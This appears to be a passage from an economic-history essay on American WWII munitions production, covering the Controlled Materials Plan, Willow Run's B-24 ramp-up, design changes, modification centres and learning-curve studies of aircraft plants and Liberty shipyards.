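The case for the Controlled Materials Plan rests largely on yearly totals. Munitions output rose from just over $30 billion in 1942 to almost $60 billion in 1943, and in 1951 the journalist Eliot Janeway credited the plan with the increase. Landon-Lane and Rockoff checked this claim against monthly figures. Munitions output had already reached 86 per cent of its wartime peak when the plan became compulsory in July 1943. By Kuznets's estimates, war output grew by only 2.3 per cent between the second and fourth quarters of that year.

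They also tested statistically for changes in the growth of each type of munitions. Growth in most types sped up around January 1942, just after Pearl Harbor, and slowed in late 1943 or 1944. Only ammunition growth sped up between those dates, in February 1943, before the plan started. When they allowed for the number of unemployed workers, the plan had no statistically significant effect on any type of munitions. Most of the estimated effects were positive but too imprecise to show much.

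The metals were also becoming less scarce for reasons other than the plan. Copper production peaked in June 1943, aluminium in October and steel in March 1944, and each then fell because orders fell. In the last quarter of 1943, agencies passed on to contractors only 91 per cent of their copper allotments and 95 per cent of their carbon steel allotments. They would probably have passed on more if contractors had been desperate for metal.

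The plan may still have made production more efficient. In the Maritime Commission's shipyards, output per hour of labour rose by about 12 per cent between July 1943 and its first peak a few months later. Landon-Lane and Rockoff treat that gain as the most the plan could have added, since long production runs explain much of it. The plan did not work properly in aircraft production at first, because the office that allocated aluminium sections overstated its needs for two quarters.

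They suggest that output may have surged in 1943 simply because plants begun earlier were now ready. That fits the long construction and ramp-up times of the aircraft and engine plants. But their tests use the dates on which the plan came into force, so they provide little evidence about the effect of the cuts in military programmes the previous autumn. Those cuts came early enough to help, but nobody seems to have measured their effect separately.

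### Substitutes and synthetic rubber

The usual response to a shortage was to substitute another material. The Ordnance Department changed the steel in many tank parts to use less of the scarce alloying metals, and Wanek reports that this did little harm to the armour or to the reliability of the parts. The steel trade weekly reported that an official had urged manufacturers to use Bessemer steel instead of open-hearth steel. A week later Penton Publishing reported that the Navy would use more commercial bronze castings to save copper. Such changes let existing factories keep producing, though engineers had to check that each substitute was good enough.

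Rubber was much harder to replace. Japan's attack cut off more than 90 per cent of American imports of natural rubber, and reclaimed rubber was a substitute only for some uses. From July 1942 to January 1944 the country needed 842,000 long tons, not counting tyres for private cars, and could expect only 631,000 from stocks and imports. The other 211,000 tons had to come from a synthetic-rubber industry that barely existed.

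Officials planned to make about 516,000 tons of synthetic rubber in 1943, but expected very little output in 1942. Of the 1943 total, 400,000 tons would be Buna-S, one of only two kinds suitable for heavy-duty tyres. Even if production went to plan, the industry would need more than a year after the loss of imports to produce rubber in quantity. A four-month delay would have left too little for both the armed forces and essential civilian transport.

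By August 1942 the government was building plants to make 800,000 tons of synthetic rubber a year. Roosevelt vetoed a bill to set up an independent rubber agency and asked a committee under the financier Bernard Baruch to investigate. On 10 September the committee recommended raising the planned capacity to 1.1 million tons and rationing petrol to save tyres. It also found that disputes between agencies had delayed plants for butadiene, an ingredient of Buna-S. The WPB's rubber branch took six weeks to get technical data released to other companies, and nobody had taken up the Soviet Union's offer to share its methods.

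Nelson put William Jeffers, president of the Union Pacific Railroad, in charge of the whole programme on 15 September. Jeffers could give orders to other agencies, but the WPB kept control of the metals and parts for his plants, which needed some of the same scarce components as the Navy's escort ships and the refineries making aviation fuel. In the dispute that followed, Jeffers got 43.6 per cent of what he wanted, according to Time's *Struggle for Power*.

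## Design changes and the Willow Run bomber plant

Even a factory with the machines and materials it needs can't settle into regular production while the design of its product keeps changing. American weapons changed constantly during the war because combat exposed their faults and each theatre had its own requirements. The changes caused the most trouble in factories equipped for mass production. Ford's bomber plant at Willow Run, near Ypsilanti, Michigan, is the best-known example.

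### Why a change costs more on an assembly line

Suppose the Army wants a stronger bracket for a gun. In a workshop that builds a few planes at a time, a mechanic may need only a sketch. He can cut the bracket from sheet metal and drill its holes to fit the plane in front of him. In a mass-production plant, a press stamps the bracket with a die, an operator drills it in a fixture, and an assembler bolts it on. Engineers have to send new drawings to every department that handles the bracket or the parts next to it, and toolmakers have to alter or replace the die and the fixture. The plant also has to scrap or rework its old brackets. A month's stock is 400 brackets in a plant that builds 400 planes a month, compared with five in a workshop that builds five.

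Engineers then have to rebalance the line, redistributing the work so that every station takes about the same time. Suppose a plane moves to the next station every 60 minutes, and fitting the new bracket adds 15 minutes at one of them (the numbers are invented). Every other station has to wait, so the plant finishes a plane every 75 minutes and loses a fifth of its output until engineers move the extra work elsewhere. In a workshop where one crew spends thousands of hours on each plane, the same 15 minutes hardly matters.

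A large plant can spread the cost of new tools over many planes, but only if the design then stays the same for long enough:

cost of a change per plane = (engineering + retooling + scrapped parts) ÷ planes built before the next change to that part

A design change that takes 1,000 hours of work adds one hour to each plane if the plant builds 1,000 planes before changing the part again, and 20 hours if it builds 50.

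Wanek, drawing on Charles Hyde's history, reports that the 372 modifications to the initial design of the B-24 bomber Ford built at Willow Run took 48,000 hours of engineering and 290,000 hours of retooling, an average of about 130 and 780 hours each. Wanek also reports that changes to the nose turret alone took another 53,456 hours of engineering and 208,271 of retooling in 1943. That was more than three-quarters of the work on all 372 earlier modifications, so the number of changes is a poor guide to the disruption they caused.

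The 372 modifications took Ford a modest amount of labour, enough to build about 14 B-24s at the rate achieved by Consolidated, the aircraft company that had designed the plane. Consolidated needed 24,800 hours to build one in San Diego in January 1943, according to *The Production Record*. The delay probably mattered more. Retooling needed skilled toolmakers, and 290,000 hours of work would keep 1,000 of them busy for six weeks, at 48 hours a week. Until they finished, the presses and fixtures could make only the old parts. The labour figures also leave out scrapped parts and lost output.

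### From bare ground to a bomber an hour

In the winter of 1940–41 Charles Sorensen, Ford's head of production, went to see how Consolidated built the B-24. He found crews working all over the planes and nothing he recognised as mass production. According to Quigley, Consolidated had completed only seven B-24s by December 1940. Sorensen claimed Ford could build one every hour.

Ford's task changed while the plant was under construction. At first the company was to make 100 "knock-down" kits a month, which Consolidated would assemble at Fort Worth and Douglas at Tulsa. Each kit had about 80 per cent of a bomber's parts and filled two lorry trailers, according to the Henry Ford museum's *Willow Run Bomber Plant*. In the spring of 1941 the government raised the target to 150 kits and 200 complete bombers a month, so Ford had to prepare for final assembly as well as making parts. *The Army Air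 Forces in World War II* reports that this meant enlarging the plant by about 200 per cent.

| Date | Event | Months from start |
|---|---|---|
| March 1941 | Construction starts | 0 |
| September or October 1942 | First complete B-24 | 18 to 19 |
| December 1942 | Total reaches 24 | 21 |
| September 1943 | Air Forces officials suggest a government takeover | 30 |
| December 1943 | Total reaches 1,315 | 33 |
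| March or April 1944 | A plane every 63 minutes | 36 to 37 |
| August 1944 | Peak of 428 planes in a month | 41 |
| June 1945 | Last plane | 51 |

The starting date comes from SlashGear's *Which Planes Did Ford Make During WW2*. Kassel Mission's *B-24 Liberator Production Pool 1940-1945* dates the start of Ford's production to September 1942, while Airplanes Online's *B-24 Liberator bomber of World War II* dates the first finished plane to 1 October. The takeover proposal and the August peak come from History of War's *Liberator Production Pool*.

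Accounts of Willow Run give several different totals. The best check is *Aircraft and Equipment*, a set of Army Air Forces statistics that lists the planes the armed services accepted from each factory. For the B-24 it gives these numbers:

| Factory | 1940–41 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 | 1945 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willow Run (Ford) | 0 | 24 | 1,291 | 3,991 | 1,486 | 6,792 |
| San Diego (Consolidated) | 176 | 1,123 | 2,345 | 2,450 | 631 | 6,725 |
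| Fort Worth (Consolidated) | 0 | 9 | 1,123 | 1,611 | 0 | 2,743 |
| Dallas (North American) | 0 | 0 | 61 | 905 | 0 | 966 |
| Tulsa (Douglas) | 0 | 8 | 394 | 562 | 0 | 964 |

The often-quoted total of 8,685 Ford bombers includes these 6,792 planes and 1,893 kits. Adding it to the Fort Worth and Tulsa totals counts some planes twice, because those factories assembled Ford's kits. History of War gives 5,467 complete planes for 1944 and 1945, ten fewer than the official count. This is probably a mistake for 5,476, the number in *World War II*, an account of the aircraft industry.

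The peak month is harder to settle. The Henry Ford museum reports 453 planes in April 1944, more than the supposed peak of 428 in August, but the larger figure may include kits. The official monthly statistics can't resolve this because they count all heavy bombers together. The museum also gives conflicting dates for when Ford first built a plane every 63 minutes. *6,000th B-24 Bomber at Ford Motor Company Willow Run Plant* dates this to March.

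Willow Run took about as long to produce its first plane as the average new aircraft assembly plant. Its ramp-up to a plane an hour took about a year and a half, compared with an average ramp-up of 13 months for those plants. But a plane an hour was Sorensen's own target, well above the government's target of 200 complete bombers a month, which the plant must have passed by the spring of 1944.

According to the USO's *Detroit Defied Reality to Help Win World War II*, William Knudsen expected industry to need 18 months to get its tools in place and another 18 to reach peak output. That would have been almost exactly right for Willow Run, but the account was written long afterwards, so hindsight may have made his forecast seem more accurate than it was.

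In 1943 the plant averaged 108 complete bombers a month, and critics called it "Will it Run". Senator Harry Truman, who headed the Truman Committee, visited in April 1942 and again in February 1943. Edsel Ford, the company's president, explained the problems design changes caused, but Truman wanted finished bombers. Consolidated had to send kits from San Diego to Fort Worth and Tulsa because Ford was not yet making enough. By September the Materiel Command, which bought the Air Forces' equipment, was suggesting that the government take over the factory.

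Willow Run's 1943 output looks worse against what Ford had promised than against the output of other new bomber plants, which had similar trouble. Martin's Omaha plant, which got its construction contract at about the same time, delivered 1,215 bombers in 1943, slightly fewer than Willow Run, and they were smaller, two-engine planes. North American's Kansas City plant delivered 1,701, also with two engines.

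### What held Willow Run back

Nobody seems to have worked out how many months each cause of delay added. Even at the time, officials disagreed about what was slowing the aircraft industry as a whole. In March 1943 Charles Wilson, chairman of the Aircraft Production Board, mainly blamed poor management, while the Army Air Forces blamed shortages of materials.

Consolidated's San Diego plant was building the same bomber and presumably had to make most of the same changes, yet its output doubled in 1943, so design changes alone can't explain Ford's trouble. Consolidated had an experienced workforce and an established factory in San Diego, so it could handle changes that were much harder for Ford.

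Ford also had to prepare the B-24 for mass production, which required more precise drawings. According to Jalopnik's *How Detroit's Aircraft Production Dream Crashed And Burned*, Ford redesigned the bomber to make it easier to manufacture and divided the work into smaller portions. Ford probably did most of this preparation before the first plane. If so, it explains little of the slow ramp-up, because the first plane took about the usual time.

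The choice of dies probably did more damage in 1943. Aircraft makers thought soft metal dies were gentler on aluminium, but Ford preferred hard steel ones. The Henry Ford museum judges that the steel dies were more precise, lasted longer and didn't harm the parts. But hard steel takes longer to cut and is harder to alter, so every change to a stamped part took Ford longer. The dies made sense for a run of several thousand planes if the design stayed fairly stable.

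Ford also had much to learn about airframes. Each B-24 had more than 300,000 rivets in over 500 sizes. General Aviation News reports that Consolidated's engineers had to explain to Ford's engineers that oversized holes, which made car body panels easier to fit, were unacceptable in aluminium aircraft parts. *Debate; Reuther Plan* reports that Ford had similar trouble with aircraft engines in 1941, when the first test runs showed how hard it was for car workers to keep to the narrow tolerances required. *The Production Record* concludes that Ford needed more help from aircraft companies than it had first sought.

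The plant also needed far more workers than lived nearby. By the end of 1943 it employed over 42,000 people, according to Airplanes Online's *B-24 Liberator Willow Run Assembly Plant*. The government built dormitories and small houses and brought in 1,000 trailers. This settlement, Willow Village, eventually housed more than 15,000 people, at most about a third of the workforce. Most of the others had to travel in each day when petrol and tyres were scarce.

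Many of the workers had never built a plane. At its peak the plant employed more than 15,000 women, about 35 per cent of its staff, alongside older men and men the services had rejected. New workers started with classroom lectures on the site, where riveters also had special training. Workers also left quickly, and in 1942 aircraft manufacturers had to hire 2,100 people for every 1,000 they added to their workforce. At that rate, Willow Run would have hired about 88,000 people to build up a workforce of 42,000, though its actual rate may have been quite different.

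Some of the shortfall in bombers may have been deliberate. In August 1943 Materiel Command received orders to give up as many as 200 new B-24s so that factories could make spare parts for planes already in service. It isn't clear how many of these would have come from Willow Run.

Inexperience and unsuitable early tooling probably slowed the ramp-up most. Design changes made both problems worse, because Ford had to revise tools that its workers were still learning to use. Turnover and housing made it hard to keep trained workers, but they can't have been decisive, since the plant did very well in 1944 with a similar workforce.

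### Was Ford's method a mistake?

*The Production Record* acknowledges Ford's slow start but calls Willow Run the prime example of aircraft mass production in 1944 and 1945. According to *World War II*, the plant produced 92 million pounds of airframes in 1944, about 8 per cent of the American total and more than half of Germany's. By 1945 only Willow Run and San Diego were still building B-24s, because those two plants could meet the services' needs.

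Critics reply that the planes came too late. Jalopnik emphasises the plant's problems in 1942 and 1943, when the services most needed bombers. By the end of 1943 San Diego had delivered 3,644 B-24s and Willow Run 1,315. Excluding kits, Ford did not overtake San Diego's total until 1945. The comparison favours San Diego, which was already building B-24s when Willow Run was a construction site, but it shows how long the investment took to yield bombers in large numbers.

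The government's needs were also changing by the time Ford had mastered the work. In September 1944 Ford finished its 6,000th bomber and planned to reach 650 a month. The government then cut its orders sharply because it wanted the longer-range B-29 for the war against Japan. Ford's expensive tools would have been a bad investment if the war had ended in 1943, and a very good one if the services had still needed thousands of B-24s in 1946.

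According to a history of the industry published by the RAF, British aircraft makers improved their methods and hired many unskilled workers but stayed highly flexible instead of organising purely for mass production. This made design changes easier to absorb, but it gave up some of the savings of a long, unchanging run. Ford also became more flexible as the war went on, and Wanek treats its method of grouping design changes as the clearest example of the car industry's adaptability.

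### Building in blocks

Under the block system, Ford built a set number of B-24s to one design while its engineers and toolmakers prepared the next group of changes, which it then introduced together. The line could keep moving between changeovers, and workers did not have to learn a new arrangement every few days.

The drawback of holding design changes for the next block was that planes kept leaving the factory with faults that engineers already knew how to correct. As an example with invented figures, suppose a plant makes 400 planes a month and each changeover takes 20,000 hours of retooling, however many changes it includes. Suppose also that changes arrive at random and the new tools are always ready by the end of the block.

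| Planes in a block | Time between changeovers | Retooling hours per plane | Average wait before a change enters production |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | About a week | 200 | About 4 days |
| 400 | 1 month | 50 | About 2 weeks |
| 1,200 | 3 months | 17 | About 6 weeks |

Longer blocks save work in the factory but delay improvements for the crews, so the best length depends on how urgent the changes are. The factory has to interrupt a block to fix a fault that could bring down a plane, but it can wait until the next block to add a more convenient switch.

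Design changes also complicated the supply of spare parts, since planes of the same type could need different ones. *The Production Record* reports that frequent model changes made demand for spares hard to predict, and that shortages and surpluses continued into 1945.

### Changing planes after they left the factory

Factories could also keep an assembly line moving by building a standard plane and having workers elsewhere make the changes. General George Brett prompted the Army Air Forces to adopt this idea after he visited Britain in 1941 and found depots there under strain because they had to modify so many American planes. Airlines ran several of the American modification centres that followed.

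General Aviation News describes a new tail-gun position for the B-17 bomber that gave the gunner a better view and a wider field of fire. Boeing's Seattle factory kept fitting the old version to avoid losing time. United Airlines workers at a modification centre in Cheyenne, Wyoming, then replaced the old tail on each new bomber with the improved one. The country therefore paid for two tails for each bomber and the labour of fitting both.

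A modification might take a dozen hours of labour or several hundred, and heavy bombers needed the most. The government eventually spent $100 million on facilities for 21 of the modification centres. At their peak the centres employed more than 45,000 people, slightly more than Willow Run had at the end of 1943. They still could not do all the modifications, which made up 40 to 50 per cent of the work in the Air Service Command's repair shops at the end of 1943. By 1944 two depots in Europe, with about 28,000 men between them, were spending most of their resources on modifications.

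In 1943 the Army Air Forces tried to reduce this work by agreeing on two standard sets of changes, one for planes going to Europe and one for those going to fight Japan. This had little success because requirements kept varying within each region. By the summer of 1944 production was high enough that factories could risk some delay, and the Army Air Forces began moving more changes onto the assembly lines.

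Queues also formed at the modification centres. In January 1945 more than 900 new B-24s, over a month's production at the 1944 average, were waiting because the centres were giving priority to the B-29. The official statistics count planes when the services accepted them from the factory, so they can overstate how many were ready to fight.

### Freezing the design

In 1940, aircraft manufacturers had asked the government for a simpler remedy, which was to freeze its designs so that they could set up production once and run it at a steady rate. The Air Corps hoped to build its expansion around a few proven models, but a complete freeze turned out to be impossible. Planes had to fight in deserts and in the Arctic, carry new radio and target-finding equipment, and do jobs their designers had not expected, such as the B-24's use in hunting submarines.

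Freezing the design of a training plane does little harm, but crews in combat may die because of an outdated gun or too little armour. The government therefore froze what it could. From September 1940 the Joint Aircraft Committee, which included the British, looked for equipment that different planes could share. Army and Navy planes could use the same bolts, pumps, engines and propellers even if their airframes were quite different. Britain also helped by ordering only types that the American services used.

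The Army simplified its truck fleet in a similar way. Under the old rules it had to award contracts to the lowest bidder, so it ended up with different models from different manufacturers. Wanek reports that from 1940 the Army could negotiate with chosen manufacturers and buy fewer models. Each company could then make longer production runs, and the Army needed fewer kinds of spare parts.

### Replacing the M3 tank

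Sometimes the services replaced a whole design, as the Army did with the M3 tank. The M3's main gun was mounted in the side of the hull and could turn only a little, so its replacement, the M4 Sherman, carried the gun in a fully rotating turret. According to Wanek, Chrysler had barely begun making the M3 when the Army declared it obsolete.

Chrysler's tank arsenal shipped M3s for about a year, then switched to the M4 in the summer of 1942 without much disruption. Its monthly shipments dipped that August but had more than quadrupled by December. The two tanks shared much of the lower hull and running gear, so the company could keep many of its machines and fixtures. It also had time to prepare. A replacement that shares parts with the old model and comes with several months' notice can reduce output less than a stream of small, unexpected changes.

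### The B-29 and the 900 changes

The government took a greater risk with the B-29, the largest American bomber to go into mass production during the war. Prichard (2022), in *Part 2* of a case study in modernisation, reports that General Henry Arnold, the head of the Army Air Forces, ordered the plane before Boeing had designed and tested a prototype. Factories could then prepare for production during testing, but any fault the tests revealed might mean changing existing tools, parts and planes.

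The tests revealed serious faults, especially in the new Wright engine, which repeatedly caught fire. One test plane crashed into a building in Seattle. By the end of March 1944 the services had accepted about 265 B-29s, but few were ready for combat. Arnold visited the Kansas plants that month and called the situation a disgrace.

Senior officers and more than 600 contractors and subcontractors gathered in Kansas to find missing parts and finish the B-29s, an effort later called the "Battle of Kansas". About 150 of the bombers left for Asia between late March and late April. A modification centre at Birmingham, Alabama, with 8,000 to 9,000 workers, also used most of its capacity on the B-29. The early order probably still brought the bomber into service sooner, since factories had built hundreds by the time the Air Forces could use them, but much of the work that should have come before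 production had to be done afterwards.

Wanek, citing Hyde, says that Ford had to accommodate 900 design changes to the B-29 after its first flight test. This looks like a mistake. *Aircraft and Equipment* lists only B-24s from Willow Run, and its B-29 totals leave no room for any from Ford:

| Factory | B-29s accepted |
|---|---|
| Boeing, Wichita | 1,595 |
| Boeing, Renton | 998 |
| Bell, Atlanta (the Marietta plant) | 652 |
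| Martin, Omaha | 515 |
| Boeing, Seattle | 3 |
| All B-29s | 3,763 |

Ford could have made parts for the B-29, but *The Army Air Forces in World War II* names Fisher Body, a division of General Motors, as the car-industry supplier of its subassemblies. The 900 changes are not good evidence about Ford, because they may have been Fisher Body's or Boeing's, or may have concerned another plane.

### Designing for the tools at hand

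Designers could also avoid some retooling by choosing designs that existing factories could make easily, as they did with the British Sten gun and the American M3 submachine gun (unrelated to the M3 tank). Earlier submachine guns had many parts that workers cut from solid metal on lathes and milling machines. The Sten and the M3 used pressed and welded steel for most of these parts. Manufacturers of cars and household goods already had presses and welding equipment, and General Motors made the M3 in a division that had produced car headlamps. The barrel and bolt still needed machining, but the guns took far less time on scarce machine tools.

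Ford did something similar on a smaller scale when it replaced some of the B-24's riveted assemblies with single cast parts. Changing a plane's main materials was much harder. The Army Air Forces tried to save aluminium by developing combat and transport planes made mostly of steel and wood, but the results were disappointing. Extra weight reduces a plane's range and payload, whereas a crude submachine gun could still work at short range.

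## Training workers and learning to build faster

Boeing's main plant in Seattle delivered its first five mass-production B-17 bombers in September 1941. It reached 100 a month in July 1942 and 200 in May 1943, and peaked at 362 in March 1944, two and a half years after the first deliveries. It took this long even though Boeing had designed the B-17 and had already built 134 of the earlier versions.

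Part of this ramp-up came from hiring, but most of it came from using less labour per plane. *Learning by New Experiences*, Mishina's study of the Seattle plant, reports that the first five planes took an average of 142,837 hours of direct labour each, not counting engines and armament. By August 1944 a plane took 15,316 hours. If each person worked 200 hours a month, building 362 planes a month would have required about 260,000 people at the first figure and 28,000 at the second, including those at Boeing's subcontractors.

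### Teaching beginners

American airframe makers employed about 59,000 people in 1940 and 939,000 in 1943, so nearly everyone in the industry was new to it. Companies could not wait for these people to become all-round mechanics, so engineers broke the work into short operations that a beginner could learn quickly, and redesigned the equipment to suit. Rotating jigs turned the part so that workers no longer had to climb around it. Hanging a rivet gun from a counterbalance let one person do a job that had taken two.

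The government's main contribution was the Training Within Industry programme, which the National Defense Advisory Commission started in August 1940. Its ten-hour Job Instruction course taught supervisors how to train new workers. Supervisors learned to list the steps of a job and the "key points" that determined whether a part was good or scrap. They also learned to put the new worker at ease, demonstrate the job, watch the worker do it and explain it back, and then check on the worker less and less often. Other courses covered improving work methods and dealing with staff. By the end of the war, more than 1.6 million people in about 16,500 plants had completed at least one course.

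Companies reported large gains from the programme, but they had no comparison group, and output was rising in most war plants anyway. The method probably did shorten operators' training, but it could not do much for trades in which the skill lay in deciding what to do next.

Toolmaking was the most important of these trades. A tool and die maker works from a drawing, chooses the order of the cuts, machines a part that nobody has made before, and fits it by hand to within a few thousandths of an inch. An apprenticeship usually took about four years, longer than the United States was at war. Splitting up the production work increased the need for toolmakers, because beginners relied on the jigs and fixtures toolmakers made to get the parts right. Companies could give the simpler toolmaking cuts to newly trained machinists, but they had to compete for existing toolmakers to do the rest.

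### The learning curve

In 1936 T. P. Wright, the director of engineering at the aircraft company Curtiss-Wright, published graphs of the cost of a plane against its number in the production sequence. On logarithmic scales they were straight lines, which corresponds to the formula

hours for unit *n* = hours for the first unit × *n*^(−*b*)

Every time the plane number *n* doubles, the hours needed to build that plane are multiplied by 2^(−*b*). On an "80 per cent curve", each doubling reduces the hours to 80 per cent of their previous level, so 2^(−*b*) = 0.8 and *b* is about 0.322. If the first plane takes 100,000 hours, the second takes 80,000 and the fourth 64,000. The 1,000th plane, after almost ten doublings, takes about 10,800 hours.

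Engineers still use this formula. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) applies it to parts of fusion power plants, but defines the left-hand side as the average unit cost, which is higher than the cost of the latest unit because it includes the expensive early ones. If the first 1,000 planes take an average of 10,800 hours each, the 1,000th takes only about 7,300.

The curve depends on how many units a plant has made in total, so at a constant rate of output each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. The table applies the same 80 per cent curve to a plant that builds 100 planes a month.

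| Month | Planes built so far | Hours for the latest plane | Average monthly saving since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 22,700 | |
| 2 | 200 | 18,200 | 4,500 |
| 4 | 400 | 14,500 | 1,800 |
| 8 | 800 | 11,600 | 730 |
| 16 | 1,600 | 9,300 | 290 |
| 32 | 3,200 | 7,400 | 120 |

A plant's cumulative output keeps doubling at equal intervals only if its production rate keeps growing by a steady percentage, as it did at many wartime plants for a while.

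The formula also explains part of the ramp-up. A plant that started on the same curve, with a fixed workforce supplying a million hours a month, would complete about 19 planes in the first month and 79 in the twelfth, ignoring unfinished planes.

### What lies behind the curve

The formula describes how fast hours fall but doesn't explain why. Wright listed several causes: workers became more proficient, fewer changes disturbed them, the time spent setting up machines covered more planes, and better tooling let less skilled people do the work. A company could have bought the tooling and planned the process before production began, but its workers could not practise until then.

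After the war the economist Armen Alchian studied the curves of 22 airframe factories, using monthly labour figures collected by the Army Air Forces. His was one of several studies that the Air Force commissioned, many of them from the RAND Corporation. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) says these early reports suggested strong "learning by doing", or improvement that comes from production itself. But a factory's total output, its equipment and its engineers' knowledge all grew together during the war, so any of the three could be the cause of a curve that fits well.

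To separate them, Mishina studied one of the factories in Alchian's data, Boeing's Seattle plant. The simple formula fits the plant's records from September 1941 to December 1944 well. Hours per plane fell by 27.9 per cent for each doubling of cumulative output, faster than on Wright's curve. But the errors in the fit follow a pattern over time, which suggests that the formula leaves something out. The clearest problem comes at the end, when Boeing cut production back and hours per plane rose by almost 40 per cent from their low point, to 21,357 in December 1944, although the plant's experience was still growing.

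In Mishina's regression with the most explanatory variables, cumulative output has almost no effect, and according to Lafond and colleagues, he rejected it as the source of the gains. That suggests Boeing became more efficient by reorganising the plant to build at ever higher rates. Much of that reorganisation is engineering and management, which a company could at least partly plan beforehand. But one factory is weak evidence, and this one began converting to the B-29 in April 1944, which may have disrupted work on the B-17.

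The fall in labour hours also overstates how much cheaper the plane became. Hours fell by 89 per cent from the first deliveries to the low point, but the price the government paid fell by only 40 per cent, from $242,200 for the first plane of the mass-produced version to $144,824 for the last. Materials made up much of the cost, and the later planes were better equipped.

### Liberty ships

The other standard example is the Liberty ship, a simple cargo vessel that American yards built to a single design. The first took about eight months to build. Later ones took about six weeks on average, as yards welded together large sections they had prepared away from the slipway. Many yards built nearly the same ship, about 2,700 in total, which gave economists something close to a repeated experiment.

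In 1965 Leonard Rapping fitted a production function, an equation relating output to labour and capital, to the yards' records. He also let productivity depend on experience, and attributed the large fall in hours per ship to learning by workers and by the yards as organisations. Allan Searle's 1945 study of wartime shipbuilding had found that the rate of improvement varied more between yards than between types of ship within a yard. Since the yards were all building similar ships, this suggests that management affected how quickly they improved.

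Thompson (2001), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, used National Archives records to get better figures on investment in the yards. Including them changed the estimated rate of learning considerably. Lafond and colleagues read his results as showing that most of the gain in labour productivity came from extra capital, such as buildings and machinery. A yard that installs a crane able to lift bigger sections needs fewer hours for the next ship, even if nobody has learned anything. If experience grows over the same months, a study without good capital figures will wrongly attribute the saved hours to experience.

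Thompson also found evidence that the yards achieved part of the gain by building worse ships. Cracks in welded hulls were a serious problem with the Liberty ships, and a yard can save hours by welding faster and checking less. Those savings look like higher productivity when it is measured only in hours per ship.

His findings make the Liberty ships stronger evidence for the value of early investment than of practice. A government could have paid for cranes and welding shops in 1939, though the yards still had to learn how best to use them.

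Earlier studies reported that shipyards' experience quickly lost much of its value when production slowed or workers left. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (Thompson, 2007) used fuller records to account for changes in the mix of ships and found much less forgetting, possibly none. This suggests that practice gained early would have lasted, which strengthens the case for small advance orders, provided that the later product is the same.

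A yard could also learn from others. In a study of 57 types of ship, Thornton and Thompson found that experience with one type, or at one yard, could noticeably help with other types or at other yards, although the result depended on how they measured it. An earlier study found only a mild effect between yards. A company new to a product could therefore shorten its practice by sending people to a plant that already made the product, but it would probably still need some practice of its own.

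### Separating experience from time

In ordinary industries it is very hard to tell whether making more of a product lowers its cost, because falling costs also lead to lower prices, which bring in more buyers and raise output. Output also often grows at a steady rate, so the logarithm of experience rises in an almost straight line over time, and a statistical test can't separate the effects of experience from those of anything else that improved over the same period.

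Lafond and colleagues saw the war as a way around both problems. The armed services bought what the fighting required, mostly regardless of cost, and orders rose steeply, levelled off and then fell. Ford's M-20 armoured car shows why this pattern helps. Production peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and dropped sharply the following spring, but the hours per car kept falling more or less continuously. This suggests that the hours depended on the total made and not on the rate of output. The opposite happened with the B-17.

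For each of three datasets, they estimated the effect of growing experience and a steady monthly improvement that did not depend on experience. The table shows their coefficients converted to percentages per doubling.

| What the data cover | Fall per doubling of experience | Fall per month from time alone | Share of the total fall due to time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours, 152 series for aircraft, ships and vehicles | 14 per cent | 2.2 per cent | 33 per cent |
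| Unit costs of 523 military products | 4 per cent | 0.4 per cent | 60 per cent |
| Contract prices, seven Army purchasing branches | 7 per cent | 0.4 per cent | 54 per cent |

They conclude that experience and time contributed roughly equally to the improvement. When they left time out of the analysis, labour per unit fell 20 per cent with each doubling of cumulative output, exactly matching Wright's 80 per cent curve. A third of the improvement a forecaster would predict from that curve may therefore have had nothing to do with the number of units made.

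This matters most to somebody who wants to build fast. Suppose the first plane takes 100,000 hours of labour and the averages from the labour data apply. The 1,000th plane then takes about 13,200 hours if the plant reaches it after two years, but about 20,900 if it gets there in three months, because the plant has had less time to benefit from improvements elsewhere. The simple curve gives 10,800 in both cases. A real plant could differ widely from these averages, since experience greatly reduced the labour needed for some products in the data and hardly reduced it for others.

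The contract-price result is weak. The effect of experience disappears if each branch has its own time trend, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect. The product-cost data are also less detailed than the labour-hours data, with only two observations per product, and the researchers had to estimate companies' prewar experience. They think the share due to time can't plausibly exceed about 70 per cent.

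"Experience" here includes both practice and any research or engineering that grows along with production, and the study can't separate the two. "Time" could include better machines and methods borrowed from other industries. The study supports ordering early to bring costs down, but it does not show that workers had to repeat the job thousands of times.

### Plants under pressure

*Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki, 2023) argues that the older learning-curve studies partly reversed cause and effect. The government gave orders to the plants it expected to deliver fastest, so a plant could have built up a large output because it was improving quickly.

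He used monthly reports from 61 aircraft plants that made 83 models. To find changes in demand unrelated to a plant's own efficiency, he looked at how many planes of the same broad type all the other plants were making. If the Army wanted more bombers, for example, orders would rise at a bomber plant whether or not it was well run. This method assumes that growth at other bomber plants affected a plant only through its orders. If those plants also shared better methods or developed better suppliers, the estimate would include the effect of that help.

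On average, a 1 per cent increase in demand raised a plant's total factor productivity, its output relative to labour and capital combined, by about a third of a per cent. Ilzetzki also adjusted for machines running longer hours. A plant whose orders rose by 30 per cent would therefore get about a tenth more output from the same resources. In the year after an increase in demand, productivity gains were 60 to 100 per cent larger at plants that had already been working close to capacity early in the war than at other plants.

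These busy plants were more likely to switch from building planes individually to using production lines. Ilzetzki calls the evidence for this, which comes from newspapers and company reports, suggestive. Busy plants also subcontracted more work, but that alone could not make them look more efficient, because his labour figures include subcontractors' hours on large sections of the plane. Absenteeism rose less in busy plants, which fits accounts of managers trying hard to keep their workers.

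Ilzetzki's results suggest that much of the learning was deliberate. Managers changed how they worked when they had no other way to meet their orders. In principle they could have adopted production lines or found subcontractors before the rush, and the aircraft companies knew how cars were made. But a production line would not have paid for itself while orders were small. Planners could have worked out the methods in advance, but companies would have had a reason to use them only if they had large orders or a promise of them.

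### Did manufacturing productivity fall?

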